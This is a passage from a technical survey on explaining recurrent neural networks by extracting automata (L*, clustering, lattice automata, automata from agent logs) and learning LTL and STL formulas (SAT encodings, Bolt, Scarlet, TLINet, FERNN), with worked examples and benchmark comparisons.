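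Suppose a network has learned "contains ab", L\* has just proposed the three-state automaton, and the whole state space is still one cell. The words ε and a share this cell but lead to different states of the hypothesis, and the suffix b separates those states. The network rejects b and accepts ab, as the hypothesis predicts, so the procedure splits the cell, using a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to draw the boundary. Each such split adds only one cell, however many numbers the state vector contains.

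Starting from a single cell can make the procedure stop with a wrong result. When L\* proposes the automaton that rejects everything, the network also rejects ε, a and b, so the procedure would find no conflict and accept the automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore check a few extra words before accepting a hypothesis, and they make the first split much finer, by default along ten dimensions at once. When they removed both safeguards, the average agreement between automaton and network fell to between 54% and 75%, depending on the type of network and target.

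In the original 2018 version of their work, Weiss and colleagues stress that concrete inputs to the network justify every state of the final automaton. A complicated automaton therefore reflects complicated behaviour by the network. But even if the hypothesis and the cell automaton agree, neither necessarily matches the network.

### Accuracy on small languages, and networks that only seemed perfect

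Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, training one gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) for each. The method recovered the correct automaton every time in less than a second. They also generated 30 random automata with five or ten states, trained six networks on each, with 50 to 500 units per layer, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. When a network had a perfect test score, the extracted automaton agreed with it on the training words and on random words of up to 1,000 symbols. The smallest LSTMs trained on ten-state automata scored only 91%. The automata extracted from these LSTMs had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on about 90% of words.

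One LSTM classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly as valid or invalid e-mail addresses. Within seconds, the extraction revealed that the network also accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, which contain no @ sign. Random testing found no such word in 400 seconds. But the extraction never produced a useful automaton for this network. After 178 seconds the automaton had 134 states, and its agreement with the network on the training words was close to chance.

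Extraction was more orderly for the language of balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. No DFA can recognise this language, but successive hypotheses covered deeper nesting. Within 400 seconds, they reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of training words. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples with random words instead of the partition method, the hypotheses reached only depths 2 and 3, because random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain nested, balanced brackets. Late in the GRU's extraction, the partition method also found an unbalanced word that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly.

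### Treating the network as a black box

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, apply L\* using only the network's answers, so their method works for any type of network. They answer each equivalence query by comparing the network with the hypothesis on random words, which gives a statistical guarantee when the hypothesis passes the test. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*, extends this work and describes the algorithm in detail. The user sets a maximum number of states or a maximum length for membership queries to make sure that the algorithm stops. If it reaches either limit, it returns its last hypothesis, which may have failed its last test.

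Mayr tested the algorithm on five LSTMs and ran it several times on most of them. The second column gives each network's error against the language it was meant to learn.

| Intended language | Network error | Limit | Extracted automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and words ending in a | 0% | not reached | the correct one in all 100 runs |
| a benchmark automaton | 43% | 10 states | 6 different ones, 11–13 states |
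| the same, with other training data | 33% | words of 12 symbols | 11 different ones, 4–27 states |
| a communication protocol | 25% | words of 5 symbols | 2 different ones, 2 and 4 states |
| sessions in an online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, words of 16 symbols | 6 different ones, 3–13 states |

A less accurate network can yield more faithful automata, as the two networks trained on the benchmark automaton show. The automata extracted from the network with 43% error disagreed with it on less than 5% of test words, while those extracted from the network with 33% error all disagreed with it on more than 5%. Results also vary between runs because each run draws its own random words, so a single extracted automaton may be one of several plausible descriptions of the network.

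The online-shop network also seemed to have learned its task, misclassifying about one test session in 16,000. But it accepted a session in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata reject this session, so the fault appears only when someone runs the session through both the network and the automaton.

Mayr gives no running times. Weiss and colleagues timed a similar combination of L\* and random testing at about ten seconds per Tomita language, and it found the correct automaton for all seven. Random testing is therefore good enough for simple languages, and it is the only one of the two approaches that works without access to the network's internal state. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later paper by Mayr, Yovine and Visca, builds on the same kind of learning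 to check whether an RNN meets its requirements.

One could also skip the network and learn an automaton from its training data. Mayr objects that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of examples is NP-complete, that LSTMs generalise better, and that the data may be unavailable. *DeepDFA* weakens the first two objections with a network that learns from examples by gradient descent, like an RNN, and can be read as a DFA after training. But an automaton learned from the data describes the data rather than the original network, so it would not show, for example, that an e-mail classifier accepts 25.net.

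### Clustering the state vectors in advance

Older methods fix the partition before the extraction starts. Omlin and Giles divided each dimension of the state space into equal intervals, which was feasible for their networks of eight state values. With 50 state values, even two intervals per dimension give 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. Clustering avoids this growth. The k-means algorithm sorts a sample of state vectors into k groups of similar vectors, and each group becomes a state of the automaton.

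The reference evaluation of this approach is a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues. According to Mayr, it compared several network types trained on the Tomita languages. Much of the older work used second-order RNNs, which multiply state values by input values at each step. Weiss and colleagues report that these correspond to automata more closely than simple RNNs do, so good results with second-order RNNs may not carry over to the more commonly used LSTMs and GRUs.

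Weiss and colleagues ran both older methods on their own networks. Each row of the table averages the results over ten networks with 100 units per layer and an alphabet of three symbols. Agreement with the network is measured on random words of 1,000 symbols.

| Network and target | L\* with refinement | k-means | Two intervals per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 5 states | 5 states, 100%, 3 s | 5 states, 100%, 25 s | 49,203 states, 100%, 240 s |
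| GRU, 10 states | 23 states, 100%, 14 s | 11 states, 94%, 27 s | 103,488 states, 6% of words covered, 500 s |
| LSTM, 5 states | 5 states, 100%, 4 s | 4 states, 81%, 70 s | 40,088 states, 100%, 237 s |
| LSTM, 10 states | 23 states, 99%, 21 s | 12 states, 74%, 63 s | 83,402 states, 2% of words covered, 501 s |

The interval method often ran out of time and left transitions missing, so the automaton could not process most long words. Clustering worked well for GRUs but much less well for LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues do not explain why.

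The clustering results also depend on k. Weiss and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 31 and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on its test set. For the GRUs with ten-state targets in the table, the best value was always 31, the largest they tried. More clusters might have narrowed the gap, but would have taken more computing time. The results depend on the sample too, because clusters can only reflect state vectors that the sample words reach.

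### Signs that an extraction is failing

When an extraction is failing, the state count often grows with every round while agreement hardly improves. Weiss and colleagues observed this with networks that were trained on ten-state automata over ten symbols and scored only 74% to 79% on their test sets. When they raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds for LSTMs with 50 units per layer, the average automaton grew from 116 to 810 states, but agreement on words of ten symbols rose only from 84% to 89%. Most of the time went into filling the observation table, while an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

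If the extracted automaton has hundreds of states for a rule that needs ten, the network has usually not learned the rule. L\* does not tolerate noise, so a few irregular answers can make it add many states. If the partition was fixed in advance, the partition may be the cause instead, and the user should try another one before concluding that the network has not learned the rule.

Growth doesn't by itself prove that something is wrong, because an automaton for balanced brackets needs more states for each new level of nesting. The counterexamples help show whether growth is necessary or a sign of a problem. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU language model trained on three kinds of brackets, which they turned into a classifier by setting a minimum probability for each next symbol. For 24 rounds, nearly all the counterexamples were correctly nested words, and the automaton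 reached 26 states. The next hypothesis had 47 states and accepted the unbalanced word [([a]]). The network accepted it too, so the jump in size marked the point at which the network stopped following the rule.

An unexpectedly small automaton may also be wrong. For the e-mail network, k-means returned an automaton that rejected every word, even with up to 100 clusters. Testing one valid address is enough to reveal this error. If different runs on the same network give automata of very different sizes, as in Mayr's experiments, the random tests are probably missing important differences between the automata and the network.

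When time runs out, the last L\* hypothesis is a better choice than the automaton built from the cells. On the poorly trained networks, the hypotheses agreed with the network on 76% to 90% of words, while the automata built from the cells agreed on only 61% to 70%.

### Alphabets of real numbers

L\* needs a row for every symbol that can follow a prefix, so it can't handle inputs such as sensor readings, which can take infinitely many values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels each transition with a range of values instead of a single symbol. The user first divides the inputs into a finite number of classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm then arranges recorded runs of the network in a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their inputs fall into the same classes. Each node stores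 the range of the network's state vectors at that point. Finally, the algorithm merges nodes if they have the same output and the centres of their ranges point in similar directions.

Slimi and colleagues tested this on the Tomita languages and on a version that replaces the two symbols with numbers from −10 to 10. In both cases, the automata had one to four states, agreed with the networks on every test word, and took a few seconds each to extract. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after they found errors in their code and in the training of the networks. The automata are the same size as the smallest DFAs for these languages, not counting the rejecting state.

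The test with real numbers is easier than it sounds, because a word's membership in the new languages depends only on which of its numbers are negative. Dividing the numbers at zero therefore gives back the original task with two symbols. In practice, finding the right division may be the hardest part. If the division is too coarse, the same branch can contain runs that the network accepts and runs that it rejects, and the user has to try a finer one.

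### Automata from the logs of language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents also produce automata, but they build them from logs of the agents' behaviour and don't query the network exhaustively. L\* can test any word on a network, including words nobody would normally enter, whereas a log contains only what the agent did in the situations it met.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tests computer security. They recorded 20 runs of at most 20 steps on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the machines' replies into broad categories. An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the runs in a tree and merged nodes whose continuations had similar frequencies. The result for each machine is a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. Two of the chains had 41 and 57 states,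 and further simplification reduced each to seven. One chain shows that after discovering a usable weakness, the agent exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't measure how well the chains predict the agent's behaviour in new runs, but they do show that the chains contain useful information. A smaller language model took full control of a machine in 1 of 60 attempts without help, and in 23 of 60 when a program used the chain to suggest each next step. However, a chain could help the smaller model without accurately describing the agent. The data are also limited, with at most 400 steps spread over 57 states, or about seven per state.

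Cho and colleagues worked with larger sets of logs from coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. Their twelve datasets each contain 6 to 42 types of action. They built each automaton from 80% of the runs, in at most 110 milliseconds, and tested it on the rest. On average, the automata could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in a new run. They rejected all randomly generated sequences and at least 99.9% of real sequences in shuffled order. They were less sensitive to deletions, and on some datasets accepted more than a third of the sequences with one action missing.

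The 99.7% score measures something less demanding than fidelity. Each state records only the latest action, so the automaton can follow a step whenever the same two actions occurred in succession in the earlier logs. Whether it could follow a run was also almost no help in predicting whether the agent had succeeded. To predict failure, Cho and colleagues trained a separate classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. The classifier ranked a failed run above a successful one about 94% of the time on its best dataset, from telecom customer service, and about 80% of the time on a set of coding tasks.

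## Learning a short formula from the network's answers

Running a network on a set of words divides them into accepted and rejected words. The learning problem is to find the smallest formula that separates the two groups, meaning that it is true of every accepted word and false of every rejected one. L\* chooses its own queries, but most formula learners take the words as given. In Ghosh and Neider's method, the words come from a loop that tests each proposed formula against the network.

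### A worked example

Suppose a network accepts *aabaa* and *baaa* and rejects *abab* and *aab*. No formula of size 1 or 2 separates the accepted words from the rejected ones. At size 1, a is false of the accepted word *baaa*, and b is false of the accepted word *aabaa*. At size 2, X a is true of both accepted words but also of *aab*, and X b is false of both accepted words. Every word contains both letters, so F a and F b are true of all four words, and G a and G b are false of all four. Negation adds nothing, because ¬a means the same as b here, and ¬b the same as a.

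At size 3, G F a works. On finite words it means that the last symbol is a, which is true only of *aabaa* and *baaa*. This size counts F and G as one operator each; written with U and ¬ instead, the formula has seven nodes.

A separating formula exists whenever no word is in both groups. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gives a simple construction that describes the first place where each accepted word differs from each rejected word. The accepted word *aabaa* differs from the rejected word *abab* at the second symbol, which X a ("the second symbol is *a*") expresses. The rejected word *aab* is the beginning of *aabaa*, so only length separates them, which X X X true ("at least four symbols") expresses. The accepted word *baaa* differs from both rejected words in its first symbol, which b expresses. Combining these gives (X a ∧ X X X true) ∨ b.

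This formula is correct on all four words but useless as an explanation. It accepts every word that begins with b only because one accepted word does, and it gets longer with each word added to the sample. Requiring a small formula is meant to rule out such lists of differences.

### Why the search is hard

Requiring a short formula also makes the problem hard. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) study formulas without negation or the until operator. They prove that finding the smallest separating formula is NP-complete for most choices of operators, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

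One of their proofs starts from the hitting set problem, the problem of finding at most k numbers that include at least one member of each given set. For example, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, each set becomes an accepted word of four symbols, with aᵢ at position i if i is in the set and b otherwise. The accepted words are a₁a₂bb, ba₂a₃b and bba₃a₄, and the only rejected word is bbbb. Every set contains 2 or 3, so the formula F(a₂ ∨ a₃), which has size 4, separates the accepted words from the rejected one. In general, a hitting set of k numbers gives a formula of size 2k.

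Conversely, a separating formula of size 2k contains at most k letters, and these must hit every set. Suppose the formula contained none of the numbered letters in some accepted word. Replacing those letters with b would turn the word into bbbb and could only make more of the formula's symbols true. Without negation, the formula would still hold, so it would wrongly accept bbbb. A fast learner would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly. The proof has to exclude negation because F ¬b alone would separate the words.

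This proof needs an alphabet that grows with the problem, but other proofs by Mascle and colleagues don't. They show that the problem is hard even with two letters if formulas may combine X with ∧ or with ∨, and with three letters if they may combine F with ∧ or G with ∨. With a fixed alphabet, the problem is easy only for fragments that contain none of these four pairs. Adding until doesn't make it easier. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that learning LTL formulas is NP-complete as long as the number of binary operators is unlimited.

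According to Mascle and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a DFA whose size is within a polynomial factor of the minimum. But for formulas built only from letters, X and ∧, a polynomial-time algorithm always finds one at most three times the minimum size.

### Reducing the search to satisfiability

Neider and Gavran search for the formula with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they construct constraints that can be satisfied exactly when some LTL formula of size n separates the words. The first solution gives a formula of minimal size, and the simple construction above guarantees that the search ends.

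They measure size by the number of distinct sub-formulas and number these from 1 to n. Number n is the whole formula, and each sub-formula may only use ones with lower numbers. The constraints use three kinds of variables:

- Label variables record whether sub-formula i is a particular symbol or has a particular main operator.
- Operand variables record whether sub-formula j is the left or right operand of sub-formula i.
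- Truth variables record whether sub-formula i holds at position t of word w.

One group of constraints ensures that the labels and operands form a valid formula. For example, each sub-formula has exactly one label, and sub-formula 1 must be a symbol. Another group encodes the meaning of the operators. If sub-formula i is F applied to sub-formula j, then i holds at a position exactly when j holds there or at some later position. Finally, sub-formula n must hold at the first position of every accepted word and fail at the first position of every rejected one.

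The four words in the example above have 16 positions. For n = 3, there are 84 variables, made up of 48 truth variables, 30 label variables (two letters and eight operators for each of three sub-formulas) and six operand variables. One solution labels sub-formula 1 as a, sub-formula 2 as F applied to 1, and sub-formula 3 as G applied to 2, which gives G F a. For n = 1 and n = 2, the solver reports that no solution exists.

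The original encoding is for infinite words that end in a repeating pattern. Ghosh and Neider changed the rule for X so that X is false at the last position of a finite word. They also asked for a formula of size *at most* n, which let them find the smallest n by binary search.

The length of the constraints grows with the cube of n and the cube of the word length. Neider and Gavran tested 192 samples made from common specification patterns. The solver often ran out of time when a sample had more than about 2,000 symbols in total, which is equivalent to 200 words of ten symbols each. They therefore also offer a faster method that runs the solver on small subsets of the words and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With the default settings, this method never ran out of time and took 21 seconds on average. About 70% of its formulas were as small as the minimal ones, but some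 were four times as large, and the average was 1.41 times the minimal size.

### Enumerating formulas with characteristic tables

Another approach is to build every formula in order of size and check each one against the words. The number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each step in size, according to a count cited in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2022). Enumeration is therefore practical only if each check is very fast and the program can discard most formulas early.

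The 2024 algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger does both. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, describe it and build on it. For each formula, the program stores a characteristic table, which has one bit for every position of every word. The bit is 1 if the formula holds at that position. These are the tables for the worked example, which uses the same four words as an illustration by Bathie and colleagues:

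| Formula | aabaa (accept) | baaa (accept) | abab (reject) | aab (reject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11011 | 0111 | 1010 | 110 |
| b | 00100 | 1000 | 0101 | 001 |
| X a | 10110 | 1110 | 0100 | 100 |
| X b | 01000 | 0000 | 1010 | 010 |
| F a | 11111 | 1111 | 1110 | 110 |
| F b | 11100 | 1000 | 1111 | 111 |
| G a | 00011 | 0111 | 0000 | 000 |
| G b | 00000 | 0000 | 0001 | 001 |
| G F a | 11111 | 1111 | 0000 | 000 |

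A formula separates the words if the first bits in its row are 1, 1, 0, 0. Only the last row meets this condition.

The program computes each new table from existing ones with a few operations on whole rows of bits. To get X a from a, it shifts the bits one place to the left and adds a 0 at the end, so 1010 becomes 0100. For F, it combines the row with a copy of itself shifted by 1 place, then 2, then 4 and so on, each time setting a bit to 1 if it is 1 in either the row or the copy. A word of 64 symbols needs six of these steps.

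Two formulas are observationally equivalent if they have the same table. The program keeps only one, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula can't change any result on these words. In the example, F G a and G F a have the same table, so the program would discard whichever it built second.

Two formulas with equal first bits aren't always interchangeable. F a and F b have the same first bits because both are true of all four words, but G F a separates the words and G F b doesn't. If the program discarded F a as a duplicate of F b, it couldn't build G F a. It therefore has to store the complete tables, which need more memory when the words are longer or more numerous. Larger tables are also less likely to match, so the program can discard fewer formulas. Bathie and colleagues report that enumeration can't go much beyond size 8.

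Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger run the enumeration on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many of these operations at once. Their algorithm can also split a sample into smaller ones, solve these separately and join the resulting formulas with "and" or "or". The joined formula classifies every word in the sample correctly, but it may not be the smallest that does.

### Combining short formulas

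The tool Scarlet, by Raha and colleagues, searches only a fragment of LTL. It starts from formulas that fix the order in which certain symbols occur, such as F(o ∧ F X c), "an o and later a c", and combines these and their negations with Boolean operators. It can't produce formulas with the until operator. Scarlet is an *anytime* algorithm, meaning it outputs a correct formula as soon as it has one and then looks for smaller ones until time runs out.

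Raha and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that empties office bins. In one accepted run, the robot passes through an office (o) and later reaches a container (c). In one rejected run it visits the container first, and in two others it crosses a wet area (w). The formula F(o ∧ F X c) excludes the first rejected run and G ¬w excludes the other two, so joining them with ∧ separates the accepted run from the rejected ones. The combined formula has size 10, but its parts have sizes 6 and 3, so a search finds the parts much sooner.

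Bolt, the tool by Bathie and colleagues, applies the same idea to full LTL. It enumerates all formulas up to size 8 and stops if one of them separates the accepted words from the rejected ones. Otherwise it combines these formulas using only ∧ and ∨. They call finding the smallest such combination the Boolean set cover problem. This problem is also NP-complete, but a program can quickly check whether any combination works. One does exactly when, for every accepted word and every rejected word, one of the enumerated formulas is true of the accepted word and false of the rejected one.

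In the worked example, a search that stopped at size 2 would fail this check. No formula up to that size is true of *aabaa* and false of *aab*, so no combination of formulas that small could separate the two words.

Once only ∧ and ∨ remain, the first bits of each table are enough, because neither operator depends on later positions. Each formula then takes one bit per word, and many more formulas have the same bits. In a test on 780 tasks, this step alone reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average. Bolt also removes most *dominated* formulas, those for which another formula is no larger and correctly classifies at least the same words.

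Bolt then combines the remaining formulas in order of size. At each size it keeps only the 100 that classify the most words correctly, a method called beam search. If it reaches size 70 without a solution, it splits the accepted or the rejected words into two halves, solves each half and joins the results. Given enough time, this always finds a separating formula if one exists, but the formula may not be minimal.

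### How Bolt compares with Scarlet and the GPU algorithm

Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 benchmark learning tasks in ten families and gave each tool 60 seconds per task. Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were the same size or smaller in 98% of cases. They timed Scarlet only until it produced its last formula, although it usually keeps searching for much longer.

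The table shows how many tasks each tool solved, overall and for six of the families. The comparison with the GPU algorithm leaves out 4,557 tasks because that program can't process words of 64 or more symbols.

| Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt | Total | GPU | Bolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,468 | 14,374 | 15,595 | 10,948 | 10,259 | 11,038 |
| Random conjunctions | 7,549 | 8,074 | 8,172 | 5,442 | 5,366 | 5,448 |
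| Ordered sequence | 1,188 | 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Subset | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1,800 | 1,174 | 710 | 1,200 |
| Random Boolean combinations | 771 | 1,440 | 1,499 | 1,226 | 1,188 | 1,235 |
| Subword | 532 | 1,182 | 1,256 | 1,242 | 1,182 | 1,256 |
| Hamming | 3 | 304 | 500 | 308 | 284 | 320 |

The GPU algorithm solved at least as many tasks as Bolt in every family. About two thirds of its lead comes from the "subset" tasks, where the words contain certain symbols in any order, as in F a ∧ F b ∧ F c. Scarlet also did better than Bolt on these. The comparison reflects differences in hardware as well as method, because Bolt runs on an ordinary processor without parallel computation. Bolt is faster on very easy tasks because the GPU program takes about 0.75 seconds to start.

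The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Random conjunctions make up more than half of the suite, and even Scarlet solved 92% of them. Results are likely to be much worse than the overall figures for problems like the Hamming tasks, which each have one accepted word and rejected words that differ from it in only a few bits.

No family uses a neural network to label the words. For nearly all the tasks, a script starts with a known LTL formula, usually converts it into an automaton, and samples accepted and rejected words from that. Neider and Gavran also generated their test samples from known formulas. Samples made this way always have an exact formula, often a short one, but a network's answers might not, because the network may have learned to count or may make irregular mistakes.

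The words are also chosen differently. A benchmark task has between 5 and 100 words on each side, drawn independently of any learner, while in Ghosh and Neider's loop each new word is one that the previous formula got wrong. The benchmarks measure how fast the tools solve problems with a known solution, but not how well they explain networks. There is much less evidence about explaining networks, and it comes mainly from Ghosh and Neider's experiments, which used the SAT-based method.

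### What minimality guarantees

A finite set of words rarely determines a unique formula. In the worked example, F(b ∧ X X a), which means "some b is followed two places later by an a", also separates the four words. But it accepts *baab*, which G F a rejects because the word ends in b.

ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ask when a finite set of labelled words can rule out every alternative that isn't equivalent to the intended formula. They classify all fragments of LTL that result from restricting the operators. On finite words, this is possible for every formula of a fragment only in six small fragments and the parts of them. One of these allows X, ∧ and "at some later point". No fragment with until is among them, and neither is any fragment with a temporal operator and all the Boolean connectives.

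Their argument for formulas with X and ∨ shows the problem. Suppose the intended formula is a, which means "the first symbol is a". The formula a ∨ Xⁿ a, where Xⁿ stands for n X's in a row, is also true if the symbol n places after the first is an a. If n is greater than the length of the longest word in the sample, the two formulas agree on every word in it. Adding longer words doesn't help, because the same is then true for a larger n.

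Preferring small formulas resolves this, because a ∨ Xⁿ a is longer than a. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that there is a learner for all of LTL on finite words that can learn each formula from some finite sample. Once the learner has that sample, further correct examples don't change its answer. The learner uses a classical technique, trying all formulas in a fixed order and returning the first that fits. A program that enumerates formulas by size does the same if it breaks ties in a fixed way. However, the number of words in the proof's samples grows exponentially.

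Giving up minimality can lead to longer formulas and can also keep the learner from ever finding an exact one. If a formula of size s describes the network exactly, a minimal learner never returns a larger one. There are finitely many formulas up to that size, and each counterexample eliminates at least one, so the learner reaches an exact description after finitely many counterexamples. A learner that doesn't guarantee minimality can keep returning longer formulas that fit the words seen so far but fail on the next word.

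The user also loses the guarantee that no smaller formula would work. When the SAT-based method returns a formula of size 9, it has shown that no formula of size 8 or less separates the words. A formula of size 9 from Scarlet may only be the best it found in time. Bolt keeps the guarantee for formulas of size up to 8 if it completes the enumeration, but not for larger ones.

The smallest formula isn't necessarily meaningful, though. In the bin-emptying example, the accepted run is the only one whose fifth symbol is o, so the formula X X X X o separates the runs with half as many nodes as the formula about offices, containers and wet floors. The smallest formula is a good explanation only if the sample is rich enough to rule out such coincidences.

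ten Cate and colleagues also propose *schematic examples*, patterns that each stand for infinitely many words. Suppose each step can have the features p and q. Two patterns are enough to determine F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q. All words with p and q together at some step are accepted, and all words without such a step are rejected. This could suit a person who describes what a system should do. It is harder to use with a network, because running the network on individual words can refute such a pattern but can't confirm it for all of them.

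### Noisy labels

Exact separation is too strict if some labels are wrong. Suppose the sample in the worked example also contains *ba*, labelled as rejected. G F a now misclassifies one of the five words, so an exact learner has to discard it. X X G F a fits all five, but it also requires the word to have at least three symbols, and that extra condition may only reflect a wrong label.

One remedy is to minimise the share of misclassified words. Neider and Roy describe how Gaglione and colleagues do this with MaxSAT, a version of satisfiability in which some constraints are optional. The constraints that make the result a proper formula are mandatory, those that require correct answers on the examples are optional, and the solver satisfies as many of the optional ones as possible. Scarlet instead lets the user set a tolerance ε and accepts a formula that misclassifies at most a share ε of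 the accepted words and at most a share ε of the rejected ones.

*Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (Walke, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) trains a small neural network whose layers imitate temporal operators, then converts its weights into a formula. Training by gradient descent doesn't require perfect separation of the examples, and the method stayed accurate on noisy data from randomly generated formulas. The raw formulas had over three million nodes on average, but standard simplification programs reduced them to about 17. Rounding the weights to true-or-false values loses information, so the formula may behave differently from the trained network.

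Labels taken from the network being explained contain no noise in this sense, because the network's answer on a word is the correct label by definition, even if it breaks the intended rule. Tolerating errors can still give a shorter approximate formula, but that formula may misclassify the words that reveal the faults a user is looking for, such as 25.net, which the e-mail network wrongly accepts.

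## Extracting formulas from networks that handle real-valued signals

Many networks read measurements, such as a ship's position or a patient's heart rate, instead of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Dividing the values into classes first, as Slimi and colleagues did for automata, makes the explanation depend on where the user draws the boundaries. With signal temporal logic (STL), the learning algorithm can set these boundaries along with the rest of the formula.

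Most papers on learning STL formulas, however, use signals with known labels to train a classifier that can be read as a formula, rather than explaining an existing network. The classifier in *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares each signal with a set of predefined STL formulas and gives the most relevant ones as reasons for its own predictions. The error rates in such papers measure accuracy, not fidelity to another network. The same methods could explain an existing classifier if the user replaced the true labels with that classifier's predictions, and the error rate would then be one minus the fidelity. None of the studies below does this, and only one, on robot policies, starts from networks that were already trained.

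### Signal temporal logic and robustness

STL replaces the symbols of LTL with predicates, which are conditions on the signal's value such as s > 1. Its temporal operators have time intervals. F[1,4] φ means that φ holds at least once between one and four steps from now, and G[0,2] φ means that φ holds now and at the next two steps.

Each formula also has a robustness, a number that measures how much a signal satisfies or violates it. The number is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. The robustness of s > 1 at a given step is s − 1. "And" and G take the smallest of the values they apply to, "or" and F take the largest, and negation reverses the sign.

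The signal in this table comes from Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal s | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Robustness of s > 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Robustness of s > 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The robustness of F[1,4] (s > 1) is the largest value in the second-to-last row from step 1 to step 4, which is 0.1, so the signal barely satisfies the formula. The robustness of G[0,2] (s > 0.5) is the smallest of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.4. If this interval covered the whole signal, the robustness would be −1.5 and the signal would violate the formula.

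### Learning a formula by gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. It works poorly with exact robustness, whose maxima and minima each depend on a single value. The other values get no gradient, so training slows down or stops. Many methods therefore replace the maximum with an average that weights each value r in proportion to e^(βr), so that larger values count for more. For the minimum, they negate the values, take the smoothed maximum and negate the result.

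This average can have the wrong sign. For F[1,4] (s > 1) and β = 1, the four values 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2 have weights of 0.44, 0.36, 0.15 and 0.05. The average is −0.246, so the network would classify the signal as violating a formula that it satisfies. A larger β corrects this example, but for any fixed β, several values just below zero can outweigh one just above it.

TLINet avoids the error by rescaling the values before it computes the weights. It divides them by the absolute value of the largest one, which gives 1, −1, −10 and −20. The weights become 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero for the other two, so the weighted average of the original values is 0.076. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always correct if the method's two settings meet a simple condition.

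The network also has to learn which operators, intervals and sub-formulas to use:

- For each temporal operator, a switch κ is either 1 or −1, and the module computes κ · max(κr). This is the maximum (F) for κ = 1 and the minimum (G) for κ = −1. The same switch chooses between "or" and "and". Training adjusts the probability that κ is 1, and the network uses the more likely value.
- For each interval, training adjusts the two end points. A function that rises and falls along short ramps marks the steps between them, so a small shift in an end point has a gradual effect.
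- For each sub-formula, training adjusts the probability of including it. A penalty of p(1 − p) pushes each probability p towards 0 or 1, and another penalty favours including fewer sub-formulas.

After training, a program reads off the switches, end points and included parts as an ordinary STL formula. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous simulated ship tracks, each 60 steps long. Three versions of TLINet made no errors and trained in 27 to 129 seconds. One formula was F[55,60] (x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16] (y > 23.77), which they interpret as "the vessel eventually reaches the port and never reaches the island". An LSTM also made no errors and trained in 19 seconds. The formula and the LSTM therefore agree on the test tracks, but these results don't show whether they would agree on tracks that the LSTM misclassifies.

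An earlier design, FERNN, builds the formula into a recurrent network. In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) give each temporal operator a cell that stores one value. To compute F, the cell reads the signal backwards and keeps the larger of the stored value and the current one. For s > 1 in the example above, it would store −2, −1, −0.1, 0.1 and finally 1, the robustness of F (s > 1) over the whole signal.

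FERNN uses "choice blocks" to choose between operators and predicates. Each block learns a weight for each of its inputs. It sets the largest weight to 1 or −1 and the others to 0, so it passes on only one input. A network with N two-input blocks can represent up to 2^N formula structures.

### What rounding costs

FERNN rounds its weights every time it processes a signal during training, so the finished network and its formula give the same answers, but rounding can reduce accuracy. Fronda and Abbas also trained a version of each network without rounding, for formulas of length 2 to 6, counting predicates and operators. On data about human movement and train speeds, rounding made no difference at any length. On electrocardiograms, the error for formulas of length 4 was 5% without rounding and 47% with it. On car trajectories, the error at length 5 was 7% without rounding and 50% with it.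 Fronda and Abbas describe the loss as minimal, which is true of only two of their four datasets. Because they trained the two versions separately, the gap also reflects how much harder the rounded network is to train.

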